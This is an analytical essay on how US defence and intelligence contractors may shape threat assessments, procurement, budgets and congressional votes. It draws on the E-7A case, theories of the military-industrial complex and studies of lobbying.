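# How defence and intelligence contractors influence state security and foreign policy

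## Defence and intelligence contractors, and what counts as influence

A defence contractor is a private firm that supplies goods, services or staff to a government's armed forces. An intelligence contractor supplies them to its intelligence agencies, and many firms do both. In the United States, contractors build almost all of the military's aircraft, warships and missiles. They also repair equipment, write software, guard bases, analyse intelligence and work as translators. Since President Dwight Eisenhower warned in 1961 of a "military-industrial complex", people have argued over whether these firms affect which dangers the government prepares for, what it buys and what it does abroad.

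A prime contractor signs a contract directly with the government and hires subcontractors to do part of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts US Department of Defense contracts in fiscal year 2024 at $445 billion, 30% of which went to five prime contractors: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics. Intelligence work is harder to count. The Congressional Research Service gives a figure of about 400,000 full-time contractor workers in four categories of service, but this leaves out bodies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose numbers may be secret.

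The Pentagon has also used the title Department of War since September 2025. It had $861.9 billion to spend in fiscal year 2025 and $1,009.1 billion in 2026, and it asked for $1,450 billion for 2027, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). By mid-November 2026, Congress had settled neither the main part of that request nor the $350 billion the administration wanted through a separate bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

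More than half of the Pentagon's money goes to contractors. *Profits of War* (Hartung and Semler, 2025) calculates that contracts took 54% of its discretionary spending (the part Congress votes on each year) from 2020 to 2024, up from 41% in the 1990s. Hartung and Semler are critics of high military spending, but other counts are slightly higher. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal Addressable Market Shifts* puts Pentagon contracts at $491.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 57% of that year's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) counts $521 billion, or 60%, excluding classified contracts. These ratios are rough, because the Pentagon can sign contracts with money from earlier years and signs some on behalf of foreign buyers.

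### One aircraft, from threat to upkeep

The Pentagon spends more on fixed-wing aircraft than on any other product, so an aircraft is a fair example of how it buys. The E-7A Wedgetail, first developed for Australia, is a Boeing airliner with a large radar on its back. Its crew look for enemy aircraft and missiles and direct fighters towards them.

The process begins when officials judge that something is a threat. Ground radar cannot detect low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon, so air forces also carry radar on aircraft. The US Air Force has done this since the 1970s with the E-3 Sentry, which is now old and hard to maintain. Meanwhile, China has built fighters and missiles that American crews need to detect from further away. Officials' judgements draw on intelligence reports and on the work of outside panels and think tanks, and a firm can influence them through the people who serve on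 those bodies. Hartung and Semler describe a commission that Congress set up to review defence strategy. Most of its members had ties to the arms industry, and it recommended that the Pentagon's budget grow by 3 to 5% a year above inflation.

Officials then write a requirement, which states what the new system must be able to do, such as the radar's range, how long the aircraft must stay in the air, and how soon it must be delivered. Small choices of wording can decide which firm wins. In 2022 the Air Force concluded that only Boeing's E-7 could meet its needs in time to replace the E-3, so it dealt only with Boeing. If it had been willing to wait ten years, other firms could have offered alternatives.

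A joint council of senior officers used to check many of the requirements that the Army, Navy and Air Force wrote, but Pentagon leaders ended that system in November 2025 with the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Each service now settles its own requirements, and officials must bring in industry earlier, partly by giving firms a suitable version of the military's ranked list of unsolved problems. The slides of *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* set out the rules in force since 15 January 2026, under which the council steps in only where a weapon affects the services jointly. Earlier contact should help officials learn what is feasible, but it also gives firms a voice before a requirement exists. Where the council no longer checks a requirement, there is one fewer group that might object to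 it.

A requirement becomes a programme when it has a manager, a schedule, a cost estimate and a line in the budget. Officials have traditionally made a formal study of alternatives at this point. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* sets out a plan to replace these studies with experiments and demonstrations of existing or emerging technology, on the ground that the studies cause delay. They may well do so, but demonstrations favour options that some firm has built and wants to sell over cheaper answers that no firm is selling, such as a change of tactics.

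In Congress, the armed services committees authorise programmes and the appropriations committees provide the money. The Pentagon requested no money to buy the E-7A in fiscal year 2027. A year earlier, its officials had argued that the aircraft would be too easy to shoot down and that satellites could take over much of its work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee both restored the purchase money. House appropriators also added more Black Hawk helicopters and Gray Eagle drones than the Pentagon had requested. Such changes matter a great deal to the firms concerned but have little effect on the total. The Pentagon requested about $757 billion to buy and develop equipment. Across all the weapons the report tracked, the House voted to authorise $1.7 billion more than requested,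 while House appropriators offered $3.2 billion less.

The US government awards many contracts without competition. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) identifies 7,294 companies that each received at least 90% of their unclassified Army, Navy or Air Force contract money without competition in fiscal year 2025. Together they received $97 billion, nearly a quarter of the three services' contract spending.

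Military equipment needs spare parts, repairs and software for decades after delivery. Only the manufacturer can do much of this work if nobody else has the technical data, which is why Pentagon officials now say they want the government to have the manuals. A firm can do well from this work even if it lost every argument over price.

### One buyer, few sellers

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. Only governments buy fighter aircraft, and an American firm needs Washington's permission to sell one abroad, so in practice the Pentagon decides whether an American fighter has a market. In the textbook case, the buyer can hold down the price because the sellers have no one else to sell to.

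Weapons depart from the textbook because the sellers are few as well. Pentagon officials, in the same acquisition strategy, count 51 prime vendors at the end of the Cold War and five major ones today for the most critical systems. And a weapons factory costs money even when it stands idle. Suppose that it costs F a year to keep a plant open and its engineers employed, that each aircraft costs a further c to make, and that the government buys q aircraft a year. The firm covers its costs only if the price p satisfies

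p ≥ c + F/q

If, for illustration, F is $400 million and c is $50 million, the firm must charge at least $70 million per aircraft to cover its costs when it sells 20 a year, and $100 million when it sells eight. A buyer that cuts its order and insists on the old price can get it only once, because the plant then closes and the engineers find other jobs. The next aircraft has to wait until someone rebuilds the plant and the workforce.

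The government would have its own reason to keep its suppliers in business even if arms firms did not lobby. The Pentagon's request for 2027 includes over $100 billion for the industrial base, meaning the factories, materials and suppliers behind the weapons. Its officials also want bigger and longer contracts. They admit that they have often cut munitions purchases to cover shortfalls elsewhere, which made orders swing from year to year and gave firms little reason to expand. Senate appropriators agreed, at least for missiles. Their 2027 bill has $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts on nine munitions, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Critics at Brown University may also be right when they argue, in Costs of War's *Other Costs to the U.S. Economy*, that sole-supplier contracts and lifetime service agreements let firms charge high prices, and that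 the military grows more dependent on contractors as it spends more on them.

The type of contract determines who pays when a job costs more than expected. Under a cost-plus contract, the government refunds the firm's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum, whatever the work costs. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on $8 million of profit, but the job actually costs $130 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the government pays $138 million and the firm makes its $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays $108 million and the firm loses $22 million.

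Cost-plus contracts suit development, where nobody knows the cost in advance and a firm would be unwise to carry all the risk, but they give the firm little reason to economise. US law forbids a fee that grows as a percentage of cost, which would reward waste directly. Fixed-price contracts suit weapons already in production. Boeing lost billions of dollars developing the KC-46 tanker for the Air Force under a fixed-price contract. A firm may still accept a fixed price for development, or bid below cost, if it expects to earn the money back on later orders and upkeep, when it no longer has a rival.

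A contractor knows its costs better than the government does. Competitive bidding would reveal some of this information. When there is no competition, the Truth in Negotiations Act requires firms to disclose cost data on large contracts. Pentagon officials list that law first among the rules they want to cut back.

### What counts as influence

Firms are present at every step of this process, but a firm influences a public decision only when its actions or position change what officials decide. This influence cannot be observed directly, because nobody can observe what officials would otherwise have decided.

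Two committees voted to restore money for the E-7A, a Boeing aircraft that the Pentagon did not want to buy. The influence of Boeing's lobbying is the difference between those votes and how the same lawmakers would have voted had Boeing not lobbied. The lobbying had no influence, however much Boeing spent, if the lawmakers distrust the plan to rely on satellites and would have restored the money anyway. The votes alone don't show whether that is the case or whether the lobbying saved the whole programme.

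The definition includes "position" because a firm can affect a decision without doing anything. In 2022 the Air Force went to Boeing because the E-7 already existed and no competitor had an equivalent. Measuring Boeing's influence on that choice means asking what the Air Force would have done if a second firm had had a similar aircraft ready. Asking what it would have done if Boeing had no lobbyists would miss that influence.

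Influence in this sense need not be harmful. An engineer who persuades officials that a radar will overheat has changed a decision, probably for the better. Influence can also produce no visible change, as when a firm uses all its influence to keep an old programme going, or two firms push in opposite directions and cancel each other out.

There are four main routes by which a firm can make a difference, and each leaves its own kind of trace.

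Money and access are the most visible forms of influence. Hartung and Semler count 950 arms-industry lobbyists in 2024 and report that the industry's donations go mostly to sitting members of Congress, especially those on the committees that handle the Pentagon's budget. Jobs also give lawmakers a reason to support contractors. Suppliers in 45 states help build Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter, so many lawmakers have a local reason to vote for it. It is hard to tell whether donations change votes, because donors like to support people who already agree with them.

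Staff also move between government and industry, a pattern known as the revolving door. A former official brings an employer contacts and knowledge of how decisions get made, while a serving official may go easy on a firm that could hire him later. Hartung and Semler assert that senior officials often favour firms in this way, which is plausible but hard to observe. They also cite Eric Lipton of *The New York Times*, who found that at least 50 former Pentagon officials had joined venture capital or private equity firms with military interests between 2019 and 2023. His count is stronger evidence that officials move into industry, but it doesn't show whether those moves affect decisions.

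Dependence, or structural power, is the kind of influence in the pricing calculation above. Officials rule out an option because the supplier would not survive it, or because nobody else could take over the work. This can happen without any meeting or donation, so lobbying records do not reveal it. Evidence of it would be an option that officials wanted but gave up for one of these reasons.

The last route to influence is expertise. Officials often cannot judge a threat, a design or a rule without knowledge that firms hold or pay for. Jon Kyl, a former senator who had lobbied for Northrop Grumman, co-chaired a commission whose 2023 report set out scenarios for a larger nuclear force. Northrop Grumman is the lead company on the new nuclear missile and bomber. The hundred largest military contractors also gave more than $34.7 million to leading American think tanks between 2019 and 2023. Hartung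 and Semler, who report both facts, acknowledge that it is not always clear whether the money shapes what think tanks argue or goes to those that already argued it.

### A threat grows, spending rises, contractors profit

If a rival state doubles its air force, a government might raise its own military spending from 100 to 150. If contractors receive 54% of that spending, their revenue rises from 54 to 81, and their profits rise proportionally. With more contracts to compete for, they hire more lobbyists. The same increases in spending, revenue, profits and lobbying would be expected if arms firms drove military budgets.

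Without contractors, officials might still have chosen 150 in response to the rival's aircraft, in which case contractors had no influence on the total. Or they might have chosen 130, in which case contractors' influence is 20. Spending, revenue, profits and lobbying are the same in both cases, so these figures cannot be used to distinguish them. A correlation between lobbying and spending does not help either, because the threat raises both.

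Pentagon budgets and contractors' revenues stayed high after the US withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021, and the industry had 220 more lobbyists in 2024 than in 2020. Hartung and Semler attribute the revenues largely to the military's new focus on China, and they presume that firms hired the lobbyists to help them adjust to it. By their account, some of the lobbying followed the change in strategy.

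The Korean War is the classic case for those who think that threats, rather than contractors, drive military spending. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argues that the Cold War and the North Korean invasion of June 1950 made a standing arms industry "more or less unavoidable". Paul Nitze, a government official, had called for large increases in military spending two months before the invasion, but it was the invasion that got his plan adopted. The United States had never had a large peacetime arms industry, so it is hard to credit contractors with the original decision. The case is much weaker evidence about the decades that followed, when the industry existed and had interests to protect.

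Better evidence would come from a change that affects firms but was not caused by the threat, such as a merger, or a lawmaker with a weapons plant in his district joining a relevant committee by seniority. If spending then changes while the threat does not, the firms are a more likely cause. Some economists have studied lobbying and the revolving door in a similar way. What the money buys is also evidence. A rival's air force might explain a larger budget but not why the extra money went to ships, although officials can honestly disagree about what a threat calls for, as they do over the E-7A. Records can settle single cases, for instance if drafts of a requirement changed after a firm's visit to match its product. A firm that tried everything and still lost its programme also shows the limits of its influence.

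Researchers can try to isolate contractors' influence on spending by holding the threat constant, but they can usually measure only the threat as officials perceived it. Firms may have helped shape that perception through the commissions, the think tanks and the contract analysts who help write the assessments. If so, researchers who hold perceived threat constant remove part of the influence they are trying to measure. To avoid this, they would need a measure of the danger that is independent of the industry, such as the rival's own count of its aircraft, and such measures are rare.

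## What a military-industrial complex is

The term "military-industrial complex" covers the armed forces, the arms industry and the politicians who fund them, and implies that they share an interest in military spending. The idea is one explanation of why officials see certain dangers and spend as much as they do on them. President Eisenhower made the term famous in his farewell address of 17 January 1961 but did not define it. Writers before and after him have disagreed about who leads the group.

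### Eisenhower's two warnings

In the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, Eisenhower first explains why the United States needed an arms industry. He describes a hostile ideology, meaning communism, as a danger of indefinite length. American manufacturers had once switched from civilian goods to weapons when war came, but he thought the country could no longer risk improvising in that way. By 1961 three and a half million people worked directly in the military establishment, and the country spent more on it each year than all American corporations earned in net income. Eisenhower accepted the need for this, but he said that so large a military beside so large an arms industry was new to the United States, and that the government must guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

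Eisenhower's warning covered the influence a firm gains without seeking it, because the state depends on the firm, as well as influence gained by lobbying. It was also more cautious than many later uses of the term "military-industrial complex". He said that the potential for misplaced power existed, not that anyone had already misused power. He did not explain how to tell unwarranted influence from the useful kind.

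Salisbury (2024) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, that a late draft of Eisenhower's farewell address used the phrase "military-industrial-congressional complex", and that he dropped "congressional" to avoid seeming to scold Congress. She also attributes to him the view that arms firms would resist any thaw with the Soviet Union because a thaw would threaten their business. He may well have believed that, but he did not say it in the address, and he himself described the communist threat in stark terms.

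His other warning, a few sentences later, was about science. Research had become expensive, and the federal government was paying for more and more of it. Eisenhower feared that government money would come to dominate the country's scholars. He also feared the reverse, that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Unlike arms makers, who in his account have something to sell, members of this elite have knowledge that officials need and cannot easily check.

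Good evidence supports the fear about money. Salisbury puts the total military research budget at $23 million in fiscal year 1938, and the figures she cites for 1945 add up to more than $1.6 billion. Throughout the 1950s, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied over half the funds for unclassified basic research in university physics departments. Evidence that scientists captured policy is thinner. Salisbury finds that universities had their greatest weight in military research in the 1980s, when President Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, relied on technology that was still at an early stage. But by her account the federal government sought out the universities, so scientists probably benefited from the policy rather than imposing it. President Biden returned to the theme in January 2025, warning of a "tech-industrial complex".

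### Who leads and who follows

The sociologist C. Wright Mills described much the same group five years before Eisenhower, without using the phrase. In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) argued that small circles at the top of the government, the big corporations and the armed forces together made the decisions that mattered to the whole country. He thought the balance among them had shifted since the late nineteenth century, when corporations bought senators and judges. In the 1930s politicians were in charge, and they balanced the claims of business, farmers and organised labour. From the Second World War onwards, corporate executives took over senior posts in government, and attention moved to foreign affairs, which Congress was not used to controlling.

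In Mills's theory, generals and executives lead while elected politicians lose influence. This can happen without anyone giving orders, because generals want weapons and executives want to sell them, which Mills called a "coincidence of interests". The generals also gain power when everyone else comes to judge political and economic choices by the military's picture of the world. Mills avoided the term "ruling class" because it assumes that the rich govern. He thought the military, corporate and political circles each had some freedom, were often in tension, and acted together mainly in a crisis.

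According to The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?*, both conservatives and liberals derided Mills's *The Power Elite*. Most Americans who wrote about politics at the time were pluralists, who saw the government as a neutral umpire among competing groups. Salisbury instead thinks Mills gave the military too large a part, and that whatever dominance it had in the 1950s did not last. In his edited volume *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex*, Rosen (1973) also concluded that civilian leaders kept control over the professional military. Eisenhower's presidency is hard to reconcile with Mills's argument too, because, according to the National Archives, he slowed the push for more military spending despite being a five-star general. Mills seems to have changed his position by 1958, when, according to *Sociocultural Systems*, he was less concerned with the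 number of military men in top posts than with militarism among elites in general. That may be a better theory, but it is harder to test, because attitudes are harder to measure than the number of generals in high office.

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering, argued in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) that the state had the leading role. In his view, Eisenhower's complex had been a loose collaboration and no longer existed in that form. Robert McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company before he became President Kennedy's defence secretary, had set up a central office in the Pentagon that treated the arms firms as a corporate head office treats its divisions. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books in July 1970, 15,000 officials arranged contracts and another 25,000 administered and checked them. They could pay a firm hundreds of millions of dollars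 in advance, or ruin it by cancelling a contract. In 1967 contractors were using over $5 billion of government-owned plant and equipment. The reviewer considered Lockheed, which made 88% of its sales to the government, close to a state arsenal with private shareholders.

Melman's later text *The American Corporate-State Regime* also explains high costs. It argues that managers in civilian firms cut costs to increase profit, but managers in the military economy have no such reason because Congress provides new money every year. The estimated cost of one F-111 combat aircraft rose from $3.9 million to $12.7 million under McNamara, even though he was famous for insisting on cost-effectiveness. Melman thought the Pentagon paid for overruns much as a head office sends capital to one of its divisions, and that its managers wanted above all to run a larger organisation, so he did not regard the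 overruns as a failure of the system.

Most officials at the time said that the armed forces served the people and were simply responding to events abroad. Marxists said that the armed forces served the capitalists. Melman thought that the military had become a power in its own right, though a reviewer who admired his book could not see how to establish whether he was right. There are reasons to doubt Melman's view. An article in ProMarket attributes the post-war military's interest in business methods to pressure from Congress on its budgets, which suggests that the military still answered to Congress. Where the Pentagon depends on a single supplier, it also has less control over that firm than a head office would.

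*The politics of defense contracting* (Adams, 1982) describes an "iron triangle" of the military bureaucracy, Congress and the contractors, in which each side has something the others need and none is in sole charge. Members of Congress vote the money and want jobs in their districts. The Pentagon awards the contracts and wants weapons and a bigger budget. The firms provide the weapons and the jobs, and they want the contracts. Adams traced how seven large firms, including Boeing and General Dynamics, tried to influence the government through their Washington offices, campaign donations, hiring of officials and seats on advisory committees. In a passage that Salisbury quotes, he says that the three sides work hard to keep outsiders away, and that their isolation eventually convinces them they are acting in the public interest. If he is right, honest and corrupt officials inside the triangle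 would defend it with equal sincerity. He recommended that firms disclose more and that Congress and the public watch them more closely.

The triangle explains decisions about a single weapon with an established manufacturer well. It works less well when the parties at its corners disagree, as the Pentagon and Congress did over the E-7A. Salisbury objects that none of the corners is a single actor, and that the triangle leaves out universities and doesn't account for change. Government officials encouraged arms firms to merge in the 1990s, and the few prime contractors that remained had far more influence in the 2000s than before. In the 2010s the Pentagon began to want products from companies such as Google and Amazon, which earn most of their money from civilian customers and can turn down defence work.

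Public-choice economists assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. *The Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper on the website of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, applies this assumption to arms spending. The key idea is that a few people receive the benefits while very many share the cost. Suppose that the country does not need a weapon costing $1.5 billion, that 150 million taxpayers split the bill equally, and that the maker earns a profit of 8%. Each taxpayer loses $10 and has little reason to oppose the programme, but the firm gains $120 million and could sensibly spend much of that to keep it going. Economists call the firm's effort rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a favourable public decision instead of making a better or cheaper product.

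In this account, politicians can also take the initiative by using their power over a firm's business to get donations or favours from it, a practice called rent extraction. Voters are badly placed to stop either practice because they know much less about weapons than the people who buy and sell them. But the same reasoning applies to farm subsidies, and it does not explain why military spending rises and falls. Taxpayers were as scattered and contractors as concentrated in 1990 as in 1985, yet procurement fell sharply in the 1990s.

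In Salisbury's theory, the military-industrial complex has no leader. She calls it an "assemblage", a term from philosophy for a whole whose parts keep a separate existence and can also belong to other wholes. Congress, for instance, is part of the complex but also does much else. The complex has four main parts (government, military, industry and academia), connected by money, influence and the revolving door. She argues that it results from many people making limited choices for their own reasons, and that no one designed it. Most of these people never intend to create or preserve a military-industrial complex.

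Salisbury gives the example of what the economist Ron Smith calls the "conspiracy of optimism". A firm that wants a contract has a reason to believe that a weapon will be cheap. The service that wants the weapon and the politician who would like to announce the programme both have reasons to believe the firm. Their hopes reinforce one another, without anyone having to lie. By the time the weapon turns out to be late and expensive, new people are in their jobs and nobody learns much.

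Salisbury also cites the complex's waste and its gaps in military capability as evidence that there is no plan behind it. This is a weaker point, because a scheme to enrich contractors at the expense of the armed forces would produce both. Her framework is flexible enough to include universities in one decade and software firms in the next, but this makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against it. She says she values full description over explanation. The framework is probably more useful for identifying who belongs to the complex than for judging how much difference the complex makes.

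### The argument in four premises

All these writers think that something goes wrong when the people who decide on military spending also gain from it. Their common argument has four premises:

1. The armed forces, the arms industry and the politicians who fund them all gain from high military spending.
2. They have the means to act on that interest, such as votes, campaign money, jobs and technical knowledge.
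3. Military policy departs from what the country's security requires.
4. It departs because these groups use their means to pursue their interest.

Someone who accepts only the shared interest and the means can say that a military-industrial complex exists, which is about as far as Eisenhower went. Saying that it distorts policy requires accepting all four claims.

The most serious doubt about whether the group shares an interest is that its members want different things. The Army and the Navy compete for the same budget, and Boeing and Lockheed Martin compete for the same aircraft contracts. Business as a whole is even less united. Rosen, summarising the studies in his volume, writes that most American corporations made less than half of their sales to the military, and that the stock market's response to signs of de-escalation in Vietnam showed investors expected higher profits from peace.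 Melman's reviewer saw a growing split at the time between firms that depended on military orders and firms hurt by the inflation the war brought.

Rivals can still agree that the total budget should grow, because the easiest way to settle a dispute between the Army and the Navy is to fund both. The premise is true if it means only that the group prefers more money to less, but not if it means that the members agree on what to buy or that they want war.

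Other groups have the means too. According to Rosen's summary, agricultural, urban and educational interests compete with the military complex for public money, and the complex does not always win. It does tend to win on military questions unless its opponents mobilise fully, which they seldom have reason to do, much as taxpayers have little reason to protest over $10.

In the same volume, members of Congress from districts that depended on military work were not significantly more hawkish than others. Crude pressure therefore seems to have achieved little, though later statistical studies of votes and contracts also bear on this. Rosen concluded that the complex works mainly through belief. In his view, people whose careers depend on military spending sincerely see a more dangerous world, and their view spreads to others. Theorists had disagreed over whether the complex deceives the public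 or itself, and Rosen concluded that it deceives itself. This makes its influence harder to detect, since sincere fear does not show up in lobbying records.

The premise that policy departs from security needs is hard to test, because there is no agreed figure for what security requires. Suppose that a major war would cost a country $20 trillion. An extra $100 billion of forces would be worth buying if it cut the chance of war by more than half a percentage point. An analyst who expects a cut of one point will consider the spending prudent, while one who expects a tenth of a point will consider it wasteful. Both estimates may be reasonable, and no experiment could show which is right.

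Critics have a stronger case against particular weapons than against total military spending. If Congress buys an aircraft the Pentagon does not want, at least one of them has misjudged what security requires, though it is not obvious which. Failed projects are also ambiguous evidence of waste. Melman's reviewer reports that the Pentagon cancelled 68 projects between 1953 and 1968 after spending $10.5 billion on them. Some of that money was surely wasted, but an agency that never cancelled anything would be taking too few risks or refusing to admit its mistakes.

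The fourth premise is that the group's interest and means cause the departure. A simple rival explanation is that the threat determines the spending, and the figures in Marcus's *Studies of the Defense Contracting Process* fit it well. Federal spending on defence was 1.2% of gross national product in 1939, 38% at the wartime peak and 4.5% in 1948. In dollars it fell by about 85% between the peak and 1948, although the arms industry had just reached the greatest size in its history. The pattern recurred after the Soviet collapse. Salisbury cites an estimate that American arms production in 1997 was 56% of its 1987 level, and spending rose quickly again after the attacks of September 2001. If the industry's strength set the budget, the budget should have held up best when the industry was biggest. It did not, so wars and threats very probably account for the large swings.

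Military spending took nearly four times as large a share of national output in 1948 as in 1939. Some writers see this as a ratchet, in which spending rises in a crisis and never falls all the way back. But the Cold War had begun by 1948, so the threat could also explain the increase.

The complex may have more effect on which weapons the country buys, and when. Rosen's summary singles out the step from development to production, which projects tend to pass with little resistance, especially when a major manufacturer has an idle production line and needs a large order. Officials must cite a strategic need, but they can usually find one. If this is right, new orders should come when old ones end, whereas on the threat explanation they should follow changes abroad. Rosen proposed examining projects early in development and timing production decisions for when factories are busy.

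Officials may also time an order this way to keep a plant open in case of a future war. The firm has still influenced the decision, but judging whether that influence was unwarranted requires knowing what the plant would be worth in an emergency.

### An arms lobby without private firms

The Soviet Union is a useful test of the definition because it had a huge arms industry and no private contractors. If profit is essential to a military-industrial complex, the Soviet Union could not have had one.

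According to Rosen's summary, the Soviet Union also had a military-industrial complex. Like the United States, it had built up large industries that lived on military orders, creating a class of people with an interest in those orders. Soviet managers did not own shares as their American counterparts did, but their careers gave them a stake in military production, and heavy industry received a favourable share of the country's resources because of military needs. The managers' natural allies were the officers who used their weapons and the ministry and Communist Party officials who looked after their interests. As in the United States, civilian leaders kept the professional military under political control.

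Soviet managers evidently had the shared interest, but they pursued it from posts inside the state. They had no elections to finance and no need to hire former officials, because they already worked alongside officials. Here too it is difficult to show that they changed policy, because Soviet leaders had a real rival to arm against. Secrecy made the evidence worse, and some contributors to Rosen's volume were more sceptical of the whole theory than he was. His findings are best taken as a reasonable case that a Soviet arms lobby existed, with much less certainty about how much it achieved.

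The Soviet case also complicates the view that the threat explains the spending. Mills had argued that the theory applied to capitalist and socialist states alike, and hawks on each side of the Cold War helped hawks on the other, intentionally or not. If Soviet arms managers persuaded their leaders to build more missiles than they otherwise would have, the threat from those missiles would explain what American officials spent in response. But a Soviet military-industrial complex would explain part of that threat, so the two explanations conflict only when one country is considered alone.

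Writers differ on whether profit belongs in the definition. Salisbury defines the complex as a system that combines "a capitalist profit motive" with the making of defence policy, and she warns that states which control their own industry have different incentives. Adams's triangle depends on private firms, which form one of its corners. Melman's theory hardly depends on them, because the arms firms he describes are already close to being branches of the state. He wrote in The Texas Observer (1991) that the United States had put military, political and economic power in the same hands, a hallmark of the Leninist state.

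The broader definition, in which people who gain from military spending also have a say in it, is more useful for comparing countries. But almost any state with an army and an arms factory meets it, so the fact that a country has a complex is not very informative. Profit accounts for some of the differences between complexes. It gives outside shareholders a stake in military budgets, pays for donations and lobbyists, and gives firms a reason to sell abroad. A private firm can also leave the business when profits are low, which the director of a Soviet tank factory could not do. A government that nationalised its contractors would remove the shareholders and the campaign money, but managers would still want orders and officers would still want the equipment.

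## Whether contractors move budgets, contracts and votes

American defence contractors spend openly on lobbying and campaign contributions. The sector spent an average of about $60 million a year on lobbying before 2001 and more than $120 million in 2022, according to two economists, Ağca and Igan. Its campaign contributions rose from $8 million in 1990 to more than $30 million in 2022. These sums are small for the industry. Its lobbying spending in 2022 equalled less than three cents for every $100 of contracts that the Pentagon signed in fiscal year 2024.

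Economists have long wondered why firms spend so little on politics if the returns are so high. Lobbying may achieve little, or a firm may keep only part of what its lobbying wins. If a firm with 5% of all Pentagon contracts lobbies successfully for $100 million more in total contract spending, it can expect about $5 million, and its rivals get the rest without having lobbied. If it takes a $100 million contract from a rival, it keeps the whole contract. A firm therefore has much more reason to lobby over who wins a contract than over the size of the budget, so evidence that lobbying wins contracts is weak evidence that it raises budgets. Legislators' votes should also be considered separately, because a donation can change a vote without changing the result.

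### Who wins a contract

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave economists an unusual chance to study whether political connections help firms win contracts, because contractors caused neither the attacks nor the war in Afghanistan that followed. The value of Pentagon contracts rose by 25% in a year, from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion in 2003. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) studied which firms received the extra money. They looked at three kinds of political connection: lobbying, donations to the campaigns of winning candidates, and directors who had worked for the Pentagon or the armed forces or had sat on another company's board with someone who had.

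Ağca and Igan (2015), in an early version of *The Lion's Share*, took fiscal year 2001 as their baseline and compared it with 2003. They treated 2002 separately because officials had written their requests for that year in the autumn of 2000, before anyone expected a war. Connected firms gained much more than the rest in the later figures, which Ağca and Igan set out in ProMarket:

| Kind of connection | Growth in Pentagon contracts, firms with it | Growth, firms without it | Connected firms' growth factor divided by the others' |
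|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 47% | 11% | 1.32 |
| Campaign donations | 40% | 12% | 1.25 |
| Directors with Pentagon ties | 55% | 14% | 1.36 |

The last column is a ratio (1.47 ÷ 1.11 for lobbying). The lobbying ratio agrees with the published result that firms that lobbied won contracts around one third larger than those won by firms that did not.

The typical firm had $1.9 million of Pentagon contracts before the attacks. Afterwards it gained almost $880,000 if it lobbied and about $215,000 if it did not. Ağca and Igan call the difference of about $660,000 a sizeable return of 5%, even for the firm that spent most on lobbying ($13.5 million). But a firm that spends $13.5 million to bring in $660,000 of revenue has lost nearly all its money, and the 5% figure compares a typical firm's gain with the biggest lobbyist's spending. If the biggest lobbyist had $1 billion of contracts and the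 same percentages applied, its extra revenue would be about $360 million. The study gives a fair idea of how much faster connected firms grew, but it does not show what a dollar of lobbying earns.

Connected firms may also have been better run, and so would have grown faster anyway. Ağca and Igan tested for this in the 2015 version by looking at contracts from agencies that the attacks should not have affected, such as NASA and the Department of Agriculture. They left out the Department of State and the Department of Homeland Security, whose spending probably rose because of the attacks. If good management explained the gap, connected firms should have pulled ahead at the unaffected agencies as well, and they did not. The whole sample had 87,194 observations, of which 31,954 were for Pentagon contracts.

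The comparison rules out the idea that connected firms were growing faster everywhere, but not that they were better at expanding quickly in a war, since the other agencies had no surge in spending that would have called for that ability. Ağca and Igan therefore checked which of the firms that lobbied gained the most. Lobbying brought the largest gains to small firms and firms with weak operating results, whereas large, efficient firms should have gained most if the Pentagon was choosing firms that could expand. Gains were also larger for firms near the Pentagon's headquarters and where officials examined the awards less closely.

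This is the study's best evidence that connections rather than merit won the contracts, but it isn't conclusive. A small firm with an unfamiliar product may need a lobbyist to tell officials that the product exists. In *The Lion's Share* (2022), another version of the paper, Ağca and Igan say they cannot rule out that lobbyists help by passing on information. If so, the firms had influence, but it may have led officials to make better choices.

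The published article states that its data cannot identify a causal link, and there are reasons to take the warning seriously. The 2015 version links contracts in fiscal year 2003 to all of a firm's lobbying in 2001, including the last months of the year. A firm that made something the war required, and hired its first lobbyist that October to promote it, would therefore count as connected. The estimates also rest on a small group, since only 4% of the firms with Pentagon contracts lobbied and fewer than 1% had a director with military ties. They have changed a lot since 2015, when Ağca and Igan reported that connected firms' contracts almost doubled while those of other firms grew by less than 10%. The direction of the result has stayed the same, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

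A test based on committee seats avoids some of these problems. Ağca and Igan summarise work by Cohen, Coval and Malloy, who found that when a senator rises to a powerful committee position, firms in the senator's state increase their sales to the government by more than 20%, mainly when the committee is Armed Services. The promotion is unlikely to be related to the threat or to the quality of those firms, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of firms that lobby with firms that do not. However, it may be better evidence of the senator's power than of the firms', because they benefit from being in the right state.

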